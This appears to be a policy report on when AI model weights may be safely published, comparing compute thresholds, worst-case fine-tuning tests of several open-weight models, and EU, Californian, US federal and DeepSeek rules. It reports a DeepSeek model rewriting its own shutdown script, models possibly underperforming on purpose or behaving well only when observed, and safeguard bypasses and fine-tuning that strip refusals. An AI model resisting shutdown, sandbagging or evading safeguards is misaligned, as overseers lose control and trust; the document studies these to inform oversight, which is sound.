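*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, also from 2024 and with Koessler as lead author, explains why compute should not determine which risks are acceptable. Other industries define acceptable risk by the likelihood and severity of harm. American aviation rules, for example, allow a failure that would prevent safe flight no more than once in a billion flight hours. A FLOP count doesn't measure how likely or how severe a harm would be. The paper recommends that companies base their decisions mainly on capability thresholds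 and use risk estimates to help set them.

In 2024, the researcher Sara Hooker doubted that compute was good enough even as a filter. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her view that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and risk changes so quickly. Heim and Koessler answered that she had misjudged what the thresholds were for. Their reply is fair for thresholds that only trigger tests, but it doesn't support proposals to forbid training or release above a given number of FLOP.

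Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that most rules for advanced AI assumed progress would come from ever larger pre-training runs. That would have made regulation easier, because only a few rich companies could afford such runs and scaling laws roughly predicted the results. By January 2025, Caputo thought this period might be ending. Leading companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large runs and were turning to reasoning instead. If progress continued by other routes, the rules would not cover it, and regulators would have many more developers to watch. Caputo proposed that regulators also monitor data, new algorithms and the compute used to run models.

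Later evidence supports about half of this. GPT-5 is the kind of case Caputo had in mind, and a rule that counts only pre-training is now much harder to justify. But Mertens and colleagues found that scale still explained most of the performance of the best models in early 2025, and Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that clever methods probably can't make up for having a tenth of a competitor's compute. A company's total compute is still a good predictor of whether it can reach the frontier, and a better one than a single model's training compute is of what that model can do.

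### Harmless models caught and dangerous models missed

A compute limit can restrict a harmless model that took a lot of compute to train, or allow a dangerous one that took little. Heim and Koessler call a limit overinclusive if it restricts too many harmless models and underinclusive if it allows too many dangerous ones. Raising the limit restricts fewer harmless models but allows more dangerous ones, and lowering it does the opposite.

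Mertens and colleagues found that, even among models from the same developer and period, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency turned compute into exam performance 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. If dangerous capabilities vary as much, and an inefficient model becomes dangerous at 10²⁵ FLOP, an efficient one would become dangerous at about 2.4 × 10²³. A limit of 10²⁵ would miss that efficient model, and lowering the limit enough to catch it would also catch inefficient models that stay harmless until they reach 10²⁵.

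A compute threshold can catch a harmless model or miss a dangerous one, and how serious each error is depends on what the rule does. If the rule only requires tests, catching a harmless model wastes some time and money, so the threshold can be low. If it forbids release, the same error deprives the public of the model. Missing a dangerous model is worse if its weights are public.

Some harms need so little computing power that no sensible limit on it would prevent them. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) examined more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed to reach a given benchmark score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri, a researcher at RAND, also estimated the computing power needed to run disinformation, phishing and voice-cloning campaigns with models of under 30 billion parameters. Ten older data-centre chips, available second-hand for a few thousand dollars,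 would be enough for any of them. Ordinary work such as transcribing customer calls or predicting protein structures took more. Restrictions tight enough to stop the campaigns would therefore affect hospitals and businesses first. However, these figures are for running models, not training them, and the harms are far smaller than a pandemic. Puri also concedes that models of this size may not yet be good enough for every campaign. The study is a reason to leave fraud to other laws, but it does not settle whether small models can help someone make a biological weapon.

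### Setting the limit low and lowering it

Advocates of a compute limit know that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls over time. Barnett, who works at MIRI, says governments should set the limit conservatively, lower it as methods improve, and combine it with research restrictions like those in the MIRI draft.

The research restrictions matter so much because a compute limit would otherwise have to fall quickly. Suppose governments start at 10²⁴ FLOP and cut the limit tenfold each year to keep pace with Ho's best guess. In a little over two and a half years, the limit would fall to about 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which a single H100 chip can perform in a month. At the older threefold rate, this would take almost five and a half years. The clusters that inspectors have to find would also shrink. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates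 that, at the threefold rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need about 1,000 two years later. At the tenfold rate it would need 100, which is about where MIRI expects hidden clusters to become quite difficult to find.

Barnett accepts that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. He considers continued progress in algorithms almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can make researchers forget a published method, so he wants governments to act early. Heim and Koessler see reasons to raise a compute limit as well as to lower it. As training becomes cheaper, a fixed limit covers more universities and small companies, and a lower one would cover still more. They say regulators should raise the limit if tests show that the models above it are safe.

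A compute limit for open-weight models has to include the right safety margin at the time of release, because lowering the limit later doesn't affect models already published legally, and users can apply training methods that didn't exist when those models came out. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can be worth 5 to 20 times the original training compute, and suggest that regulators might leave a margin of about a factor of ten for future improvements.

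## Can tests show that a model is safe to release with open weights?

Training compute only roughly indicates what a model can do, so anyone deciding whether to publish the weights will want to test the model itself. This is fairly straightforward for a closed model, because customers use much the same system that the testers examined and the company can respond if something goes wrong. With an open-weight model, testers have to estimate what it could do after other people modify it, and the developer can't withdraw the weights if that estimate is too low.

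### Why ordinary tests are not enough

Developers have often judged the risk of an open-weight release by sending the model harmful requests and counting how many it refuses. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, criticise this approach because it tests only the released version of the model, which a determined attacker will modify.

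A high refusal rate can be weak evidence that a model is safe. Five days after Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, FAR.AI researchers Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) reported in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model complied with only 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. With a simple bypass, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests.

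Refusals can also make a model seem less capable in tests than it is. One of OpenAI's biology tests requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. Human experts score about 20%. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored zero as released because it refused to answer. After OpenAI retrained it to comply and trained it further in biology, it scored higher than the experts.

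### What worst-case testing adds

In worst-case testing, the developer modifies its own model as a capable attacker might, then tests the result. Wallace and colleagues call their version malicious fine-tuning. They retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests, then train it further in a dangerous field, with tools such as a web browser. Removing the refusals reveals abilities the model already has, and the further training may add new ones. The developer keeps the modified model private.

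The result of a safety test depends on what kind of attacker the testers assume. Wallace and colleagues assumed a technically skilled group that could collect specialist data and spend at least a million dollars on computing, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. The last assumption makes sense because a group that could build its own model would gain much less from downloading one.

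Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers vague or unstated, which makes test results hard to interpret or compare. He wants testers to describe the attacker in advance by technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time. Showing that a model is no use to an amateur over a weekend doesn't rule out that it could help a funded team over a year.

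### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI published the weights of two gpt-oss models in August 2025, after delaying the release for more safety testing. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI focused on the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and on biology and hacking. OpenAI also tracks whether models can improve AI systems, but the researchers left this out because the model was not close to OpenAI's High threshold and a little more training seemed unlikely to change that.

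OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists two questions for the release decision. The absolute question was whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach OpenAI's High capability level in biology and chemistry or in hacking. The marginal question was whether publishing the model would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. The researchers compared the model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

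The table shows how gpt-oss did on OpenAI's four biology tests after malicious fine-tuning.

| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 1 point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Written answers on the stages of creating a threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
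| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |

The model did well on written questions but was still worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols, even though the researchers had created training data for that skill. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser.

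For hacking, the researchers trained the model on 264 puzzles from security competitions, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable software, then tested it on professional-level puzzles kept out of the training. Any improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, and the model still scored below o3. Every model, including o3, also failed on all five simulated company networks unless it received hints.

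The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching published source code for flaws could perhaps make that many attempts, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

OpenAI's internal safety committee reviewed the evidence and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field, even after fine-tuning with some of the best methods available. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. OpenAI then published the weights. Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to that decision, which also considered factors such as the available safeguards.

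The study is good evidence about marginal risk. The researchers did not fine-tune the other open-weight models, so they probably underestimated those models and erred on the side of caution by overstating how much of an advance gpt-oss was.

The conclusion about absolute risk is weaker because it relies on o3 being safely below High. Ryan Greenblatt estimated a 35% chance that o3 was above the companies' own thresholds. OpenAI had also treated ChatGPT Agent, another of its products, as High in biology only weeks before. o3's margin below High may therefore have been small in biology. It was much larger in hacking, where even o3 had failed on every network when given no hints.

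Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI compared its model with a changing baseline, under its own framework and without outside oversight. SecureBio's involvement only partly answers these objections. Outsiders helped with some of the biology tests, but OpenAI chose the standard and made the decision. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of releases could reach High capability without any single model making a clear jump.

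### Thinking Machines' tests of Inkling

In 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines published the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that neither was among the most capable models, so the company mainly considered whether releasing them would add material risk beyond that posed by existing open-weight models. It also considered whether the models' ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising them, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

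Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling:

- Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules on general misuse.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including about suicide and eating disorders.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Apollo Research looked for behaviour that could lead to loss of control, such as scheming and sabotage.

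They found no ability in Inkling that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. They also did not find its safeguards to be meaningfully weaker than those of comparable models.

Thinking Machines also fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and tested them itself. These versions gave no new help with weapons or hacking and were comparable to existing open-weight models. The company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

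Using outside testers before release is an improvement on a purely internal process. But the company describes the results only in general terms, without scores, so readers can't tell how close the models came to any threshold. It also describes training the models to comply but, unlike OpenAI, no extra training to make them better at biology or hacking. Testing without that extra training is reasonable for a model well behind the leaders, but would be insufficient for one that might be a few weeks of specialist training away from a dangerous ability.

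The standard also considers only the risk a release adds to what is already available, so it is easy to meet once other developers have published something equally dangerous. Thinking Machines acknowledges that it will have to change its approach as its models get closer to the frontier. It has not yet decided what evidence should justify each step towards open weights or how to treat uncertainty.

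### Moonshot's filtered data

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less dangerous before publishing it by removing cyber-related data from the training text and reinforcement learning tasks, while keeping general programming. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without these measures. Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

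According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and must run code of its choice on the target. It succeeds if any of three attempts works.

The comparison is useful because developers rarely publish results with and without a safety measure. Filtering doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19.0%, but an attacker could make up much of the difference by trying more often. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, a score of 81.0% within three attempts would mean a 42.5% chance of success per attempt (1 − 0.575³ ≈ 0.81). The filtered model would then exceed the unfiltered model's 90.5% by its fifth attempt. Real tasks vary in difficulty, and the filtered model may be unable to do some of them however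 often it tries, so filtering probably hinders an attacker more than this estimate implies.

An attacker could also train the model on the filtered-out data, though this would take specialist material and a lot of computing. The unfiltered version's 90.5% may therefore be the more relevant figure for a worst-case estimate.

OpenAI's filtering results were more discouraging. For gpt-oss, it roughly halved the text drawn from several biology datasets, but the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. Halving a dataset is much milder than removing dangerous documents altogether, so this result doesn't contradict the more promising filtering experiments that Tse and colleagues describe.

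Moonshot's score is also weak evidence about safety because the test is unpublished. Outsiders can't rerun it, judge how hard the tasks are or check whether they resemble real attacks. Moonshot said K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, but Maier points out that outsiders can't check that comparison either. FAR.AI tested the model after its release, but it measured the model's willingness to help rather than its hacking skill.

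British and American government testers had published some results for the earlier Kimi K3 on a test called ExploitBench. TechInformed gives its score as 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2%. Those figures can't be compared with Moonshot's 81.0% because the two tests contain different tasks.

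### How tests can mislead

A model may fail a test because the testers did not bring out its full ability. In OpenAI's hacking tests, gpt-oss often failed for mundane reasons, such as misjudging time limits, struggling with its tools and abandoning promising approaches too soon. Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways to improve its performance, but none added more than four percentage points. However, they used fairly simple software around the model, and they note that others have had better results by dividing work among several cooperating copies. Their training data also contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, which a serious attacker would want most.

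Practical obstacles can also limit testers. The two governments tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights, but they ran only some of their usual tests because of how the company hosted the model. Their overall estimate was less precise because it relied on ExploitBench alone. AISI planned to test the model more fully once it could download the weights, which would be too late to inform the decision to release them. Outside testers need access before the public gets it, as Inkling's testers had.

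Models can also improve after release. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, for example, describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning. According to Maier, hacking ability rose steadily during this training, and even the filtered model was substantially better at writing exploits than K3. Anyone could download K3 from July 2026, so another group with enough money and skill could have trained it in a similar way without filtering the data. The British and American results were accurate for K3 as it stood in July, but they did not show how well it could hack by October if someone trained it further.

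Testers can strengthen a weak test by trying more methods, but they can't try methods that nobody has invented yet. Later attackers may also combine the model with other models or with better tools. However, Thinking Machines points out that a model too risky to publish today may become less risky as defences improve.

A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. It might deliberately do badly on dangerous tasks, or behave well only when it expects to be observed. Thinking Machines asked Apollo Research to check Inkling for this kind of awareness. Fine-tuning offers some protection against deliberate underperformance because it rewards success. The protection is incomplete, since training can't reward an ability that the model never uses. Fine-tuning also does little to reveal how a model would behave unobserved. For misuse, unobserved behaviour matters less than ability, because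 users can retrain a published model to behave as they like.

Tests can also overstate a model's danger. Most of OpenAI's biology tests used harmless tasks as stand-ins for the skills an attacker would need, so a government that treated every high score as proof of danger would block some harmless models.

Finally, some developers don't test their models, or at least don't publish the results. Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss but presented no comparable evaluations. Z.AI, by contrast, delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks in August 2026 for testing and stronger controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Both choices were voluntary. Better testing methods don't help if developers don't use them, so a release rule based on tests would have to make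 testing compulsory.

### Why pause advocates don't trust tests

PauseAI does not think tests are enough on their own. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the research institute Mila, as telling Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can reveal that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." Krueger did not expect any amount of investment to change this in the foreseeable future.

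Simple statistics support part of his point. The tests of Kimi K3 included 41 tasks based on flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser. K3 did not gain full control of the program in any of them, while the strongest comparison models did so in an average of 20. If the 41 flaws are a random sample of similar ones, a model able to exploit 7% of such flaws would still have about a 5% chance of failing on all 41 (0.93⁴¹ ≈ 0.05). So the result is good evidence that K3 was much weaker than the strongest models, but it doesn't rule out a success rate of a few per cent, which might be enough for an attacker who has a hundred flaws to choose from and needs only one success.

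More test tasks would narrow the uncertainty about the kind of attack being tested, but they would not reveal a danger the testers had never considered. Since nobody can recall published weights, pause advocates conclude that a reassuring test result can't justify releasing a powerful model. They would rather stop developers from training it.

### Whether a safety margin is enough

Supporters of a capability limit can reply that engineers don't need perfect tests if they leave enough room for error. Under a worst-case test with a safety margin, a developer could publish the weights only if

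tested ability + ability the testers missed + ability gained after release < dangerous level

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 60 on some test. Testers fine-tune a new model as an attacker would, and it scores 35. They add a margin of 20 points, 5 for anything they missed and 15 for later improvements. The total is 55, so the developer may publish the model. If the model had scored 45 after fine-tuning, the total would have been 65, and the developer would have had to withhold it even though no test had found it dangerous.

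Testers can estimate how much ability they missed by trying several methods or having separate teams attack the same model. If the scores are similar, the allowance for missed ability can be small. OpenAI's additional hacking experiments are evidence of this kind because they raised scores by at most four points, though a single company ran them all.

The margin for later improvements is harder to set, partly because it depends on how long the margin must last. Published weights remain available indefinitely, but the margin only has to last until defenders can handle the capabilities the model might gain. Defenders need far longer to prepare for a new pathogen than to fix a software flaw, so the margin should be much wider for biology.

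The test score at which a model becomes dangerous is also hard to determine. OpenAI defines High by what a person could accomplish with the model, and treats test scores only as indications. If experts disagree by 20 points about the dangerous score, the margin has to cover that disagreement too. A margin that wide will block many harmless models, including some that would have helped defenders.

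The evidence supports relying on tests when a model is far below the dangerous level. In hacking tests, gpt-oss failed on every simulated network when given no hints, and training with OpenAI's best methods barely improved it. Small errors in the tests would not have changed the conclusion that it was below the dangerous level. A general refusal to rely on tests would make little sense for such a model or a much weaker one.

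The evidence for the most capable models favours the pause advocates. In February 2026, even after extensive tests, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state weapons programmes, and it warned that ruling out its next threshold might soon become "difficult or impossible". OpenAI had the same problem when assessing Astra's hacking ability that August. Both models were closed, so their developers could keep them behind filters and monitoring. If testers can't establish that a model is below a threshold, they also can't establish that it is below it by a safe margin.

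A strict margin would therefore keep such a model's weights private, which is also what pause advocates want. The two sides would still disagree about training the model, because the margin restricts only publication. They would also disagree about weaker models when the concern is a danger that nobody knows how to test for, since there would be no test score to add a margin to.

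## Which definitions do laws and developers use?

The European Union, California and a bill in the US Congress all use training compute to decide which developers must assess their models. They then use the model's capabilities, or the harm it might cause, to decide what the developer must do. A policy that the Chinese developer DeepSeek published in December 2026 doesn't use compute. Only some of these rules would let anyone stop a company from publishing a model's weights.

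### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, has a category for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model belongs in it if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the law presumes that they do once training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. This total includes compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data. A developer that distils a stronger model may therefore have to count the compute used to generate that model's outputs, but the Act does not mention the far larger amount used to train the stronger model.

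A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can then argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite the compute, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. So the threshold mainly shifts the burden of proof from the Commission, which has to show that a model below it belongs in the systemic-risk category, to the developer of a model above it.

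The Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It considers the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. The hypothetical model in the first section was trained with 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and is only four months behind the leader. It falls below the threshold, but the Commission could still designate it because of its test results. The Act presumes that a model has a large impact on the European market if at least 10,000 registered business users have access to it. Users are harder to count for open-weight models because nobody has to register to run a downloaded file.

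A developer that publishes a model's weights under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation that the Act requires for other general-purpose models. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption ends once a model falls into the systemic-risk category. The developer must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, whether or not it plans to publish the weights.

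The law does less to constrain people who modify a published model. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally counts as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that is more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Removing a model's safeguards can take about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so someone who does this and republishes the model would not take on a provider's duties. The original developer has to anticipate such modifications when it assesses the model.

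Capability becomes more important in the EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), signatories must set clear, measurable thresholds for acceptable risk in each area they identify, and explain how those thresholds guide their decisions. The code names four areas that every signatory has to cover:

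- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has tiers for the same four risks. A signatory that finds a model's risk unacceptable has to reduce the risk or hold the model back. But the companies write their own thresholds, and Meta, which had published the weights of its Llama models, declined to sign in 2025.

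The code also contains a small relative rule. Signatories must protect a model's weights from theft until they publish or delete them, but a model less capable than one already available for download is exempt. The exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little from stealing such a model. Each stronger open-weight release therefore reduces the number of closed models that companies must guard under the code.

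### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU figure. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but is not a frontier model in California. The European Commission can also designate models below its threshold, but SB 53 gives no California regulator that power.

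Every developer must publish a basic report when it releases a frontier model. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and summarise its assessments in the release report. The law defines catastrophic risk by the harm a model might contribute to, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The harm must also occur in a way the law specifies, such as through expert-level help with a biological weapon.

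SB 53 gives some legal force to the voluntary capability limits that large developers write for themselves. A large developer must follow its own framework, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. If a developer's framework rules out publishing the weights of a model that can help novices make weapons, publishing them would break the law. However, a developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 itself sets no capability level at which a developer must withhold a model, and it gives no official the power to block a release.

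An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by forbidding developers from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable critical harm. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. Newsom vetoed it in 2024, partly because he thought that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53 kept the 10²⁶ threshold but dropped the prohibition. Newsom's objection still applies, but missing a dangerous model matters less under SB 53, because the law would have required the developer to publish a report and would not have prohibited the release.

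### How the FRONTIER Act combines compute and capability

In July 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives that would set federal rules for the most advanced models. It would override state requirements for AI developers on risk disclosure, auditing and incident reporting, and so would probably displace much of SB 53. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

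The bill uses California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and its definition of catastrophic risk is also very close to California's. To count as a catastrophic risk, a danger has to meet all of these conditions:

- It comes from a frontier model, which means one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.
- It is foreseeable and material.
- The model would materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
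- The model would do so by giving help with a weapon that is "not publicly available", by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes a compute condition, so a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations cannot pose such a risk under the bill, even if testers find that it can guide a novice through making a pathogen. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations is covered even if it has no dangerous abilities, but its developer can report finding no catastrophic risk. The bill therefore makes it far easier to correct for covering a harmless model than for missing a dangerous one.

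The bill doesn't settle how to treat a model when another open-weight model already offers the same dangerous help. It excludes information that people can find in much the same form from sources other than general-purpose AI models. That resembles a pre-AI baseline, because help available only from other AI models would not be excluded. But the bill also counts help with weapons only if it is "not publicly available", and a developer could argue that anything a downloadable model can do is publicly available. On that reading, the first dangerous open-weight release would make later ones easier to defend. A court might therefore have to choose between absolute and marginal risk.

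Duties increase with the size of the developer. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it deploys a new model and notify the government of serious incidents. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also publish a risk framework, follow it, and pay for a yearly audit. At $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, the company must hire a government-licensed organisation to assess whether its safeguards are adequate. Safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and likelihood of both. This test is closer to Greenblatt's way of judging open-weight releases, which weighs expected deaths against benefits, than to a fixed capability limit.

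### Later training and a threshold that can only rise

The FRONTIER Act counts the operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification. Suppose a company downloads a model that took 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train and adds 3 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the result is a frontier model, although neither stage would have passed the threshold alone. Rules that count only pre-training would miss this model at the same threshold.

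The FRONTIER Act may also cover people whom nobody meant to regulate. If a published model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, a hobbyist's fine-tuned copy also has a total above 10²⁶. Read literally, the bill could make the hobbyist a frontier developer who has to publish a report. The EU guidelines avoid this with their one-third rule, but the FRONTIER Act has no such rule. It tells officials to define which changes to a model are substantial, though it would be better to settle the matter in the definition of a frontier developer.

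The bill lets the Commerce Department's under secretary for AI security raise the compute threshold, but not lower it. Officials would have to review the threshold at least every two years and publish their reasons for changing or keeping it. They are supposed to set it to cover models that present catastrophic risk and leave out those that don't, accounting for advances in algorithms and hardware.

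Those instructions conflict. If progress continues at Ho's best guess for the rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁴ in two years. At their first review, officials would need a much lower threshold to keep covering the same capability, but they could only keep or raise the current one. Congress would have to pass a new law to lower it. The power to raise the threshold is still useful, since cheaper computing will bring more harmless models above a fixed threshold. The European Commission, by contrast, can raise or lower the EU threshold.

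### Publishing weights as a substantial modification

The FRONTIER Act does not separately define an open-weight frontier model. It deals with open weights mainly through the term "substantial modification", which means a significant change to a developer's deployment of a model that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Examples in the bill include releasing the model's weights, letting customers fine-tune it, and adding new features.

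A company might, for example, offer a model as a hosted service in March, with filters and monitoring, and publish the weights in June. The June release could count as a substantial modification even though the model and its training compute haven't changed. The company would then have to publish a second report with its risk assessments and their results, and an assessment that relied on the filters would no longer be enough. The bill therefore accounts for the added risk that the same model can pose once anyone can download it.

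The bill's main weakness is that it lets the developer publish its report "before, or concurrently with" the release, so the public might first see the risk assessment when it is too late to keep the model private. Requiring the report some weeks before any release of weights would make this part of the bill much more useful. The bill also leaves officials to write the criteria for which changes are substantial.

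### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the same month, covers AI systems whose development used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. If renting an H100 chip costs $3 an hour, $100 million buys about 33 million hours. That is about 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations if each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, or 1.2 × 10²⁶ at a more optimistic 10¹⁵. If prices halve, the threshold in operations doubles without any official changing it.

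The bill would require companies to be able to shut these systems down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so after a dangerous incident. It would apply only to companies that give others access through a hosted service or similar means and earn at least $500 million a year from the technology. A developer that only publishes weights would normally fall outside it. However, when officials update the definitions each year, they would have to consider how developers make weights available.

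### DeepSeek's three tiers

In December 2025 Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reported that DeepSeek did not appear to have tested its V3.2 model for safety before releasing it. On 3 December 2026 the company published a 12-page summary of a policy that sets conditions for releasing weights. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that, under the policy, DeepSeek evaluates downloadable models separately from those it offers through its website and API. A model approved for hosting does not automatically qualify for open release.

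The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which closely match the four areas in the EU code. To determine a new model's tier, DeepSeek compares it in each area with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models that customers can use.

- **L1:** The model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek can publish the weights after its usual safety tests.
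- **L2:** The model matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but not the leading closed ones. DeepSeek has to analyse how close it is to the company's red lines, reduce the risks, and get approval from an internal ethics committee.
- **L3:** The model matches or beats the leading closed models. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless the analysis shows a documented safety margin below the red lines.

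The following table applies the tiers to an invented model, with invented test scores out of 100.

| Risk area | Strongest open-weight model | Leading closed model | New model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 80 | 70 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 50 | 65 | 45 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 55 | 60 | 62 | L3 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 55 | 38 | L1 |

The new model averages about 54, well below the leading closed model's 65, so a rule based on overall ability might treat it as safely behind the frontier. But DeepSeek's policy judges each area separately, and the model's score puts it in L3 for manipulation, so the company can't publish the weights without a safety margin.

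Like other relative limits, though, the tiers loosen as open-weight models improve. If another company publishes a model that scores 75 on cyberattacks, DeepSeek's model, still at 70, drops from L2 to L1 in that area and no longer needs the extra analysis. A fixed red line applied in every tier would prevent this, but the policy requires the red-line analysis only at L2 and above.

For the most capable models, however, the policy works more like a capability limit. A model that matches the best closed model may still be published if both are far below the red lines, and a model slightly behind the best closed one is not exempt from approval. The red lines draw on a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), describes five red lines across the four areas. They take into account where someone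 deploys the model, who might misuse it and what it enables them to do.

DeepSeek also promises to test models without the safeguards of its hosted service before publishing the weights. Concordia AI had recently found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12% of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). But this falls short of worst-case testing, because a little fine-tuning could remove the safety margin it measures.

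The policy leaves much to DeepSeek's judgement. ChinaTechNews reports that it relies on experts rather than fixed numerical limits and doesn't commit the company to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin. The ethics committee has at least seven members from the company's management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and can invite outside experts. The policy separates the teams that evaluate models from those that release them, which should help, but people responsible for products still sit on the committee that gives approval. Future model cards, the documents that accompany a release, will have to state which risks DeepSeek assessed and why it decided to publish.

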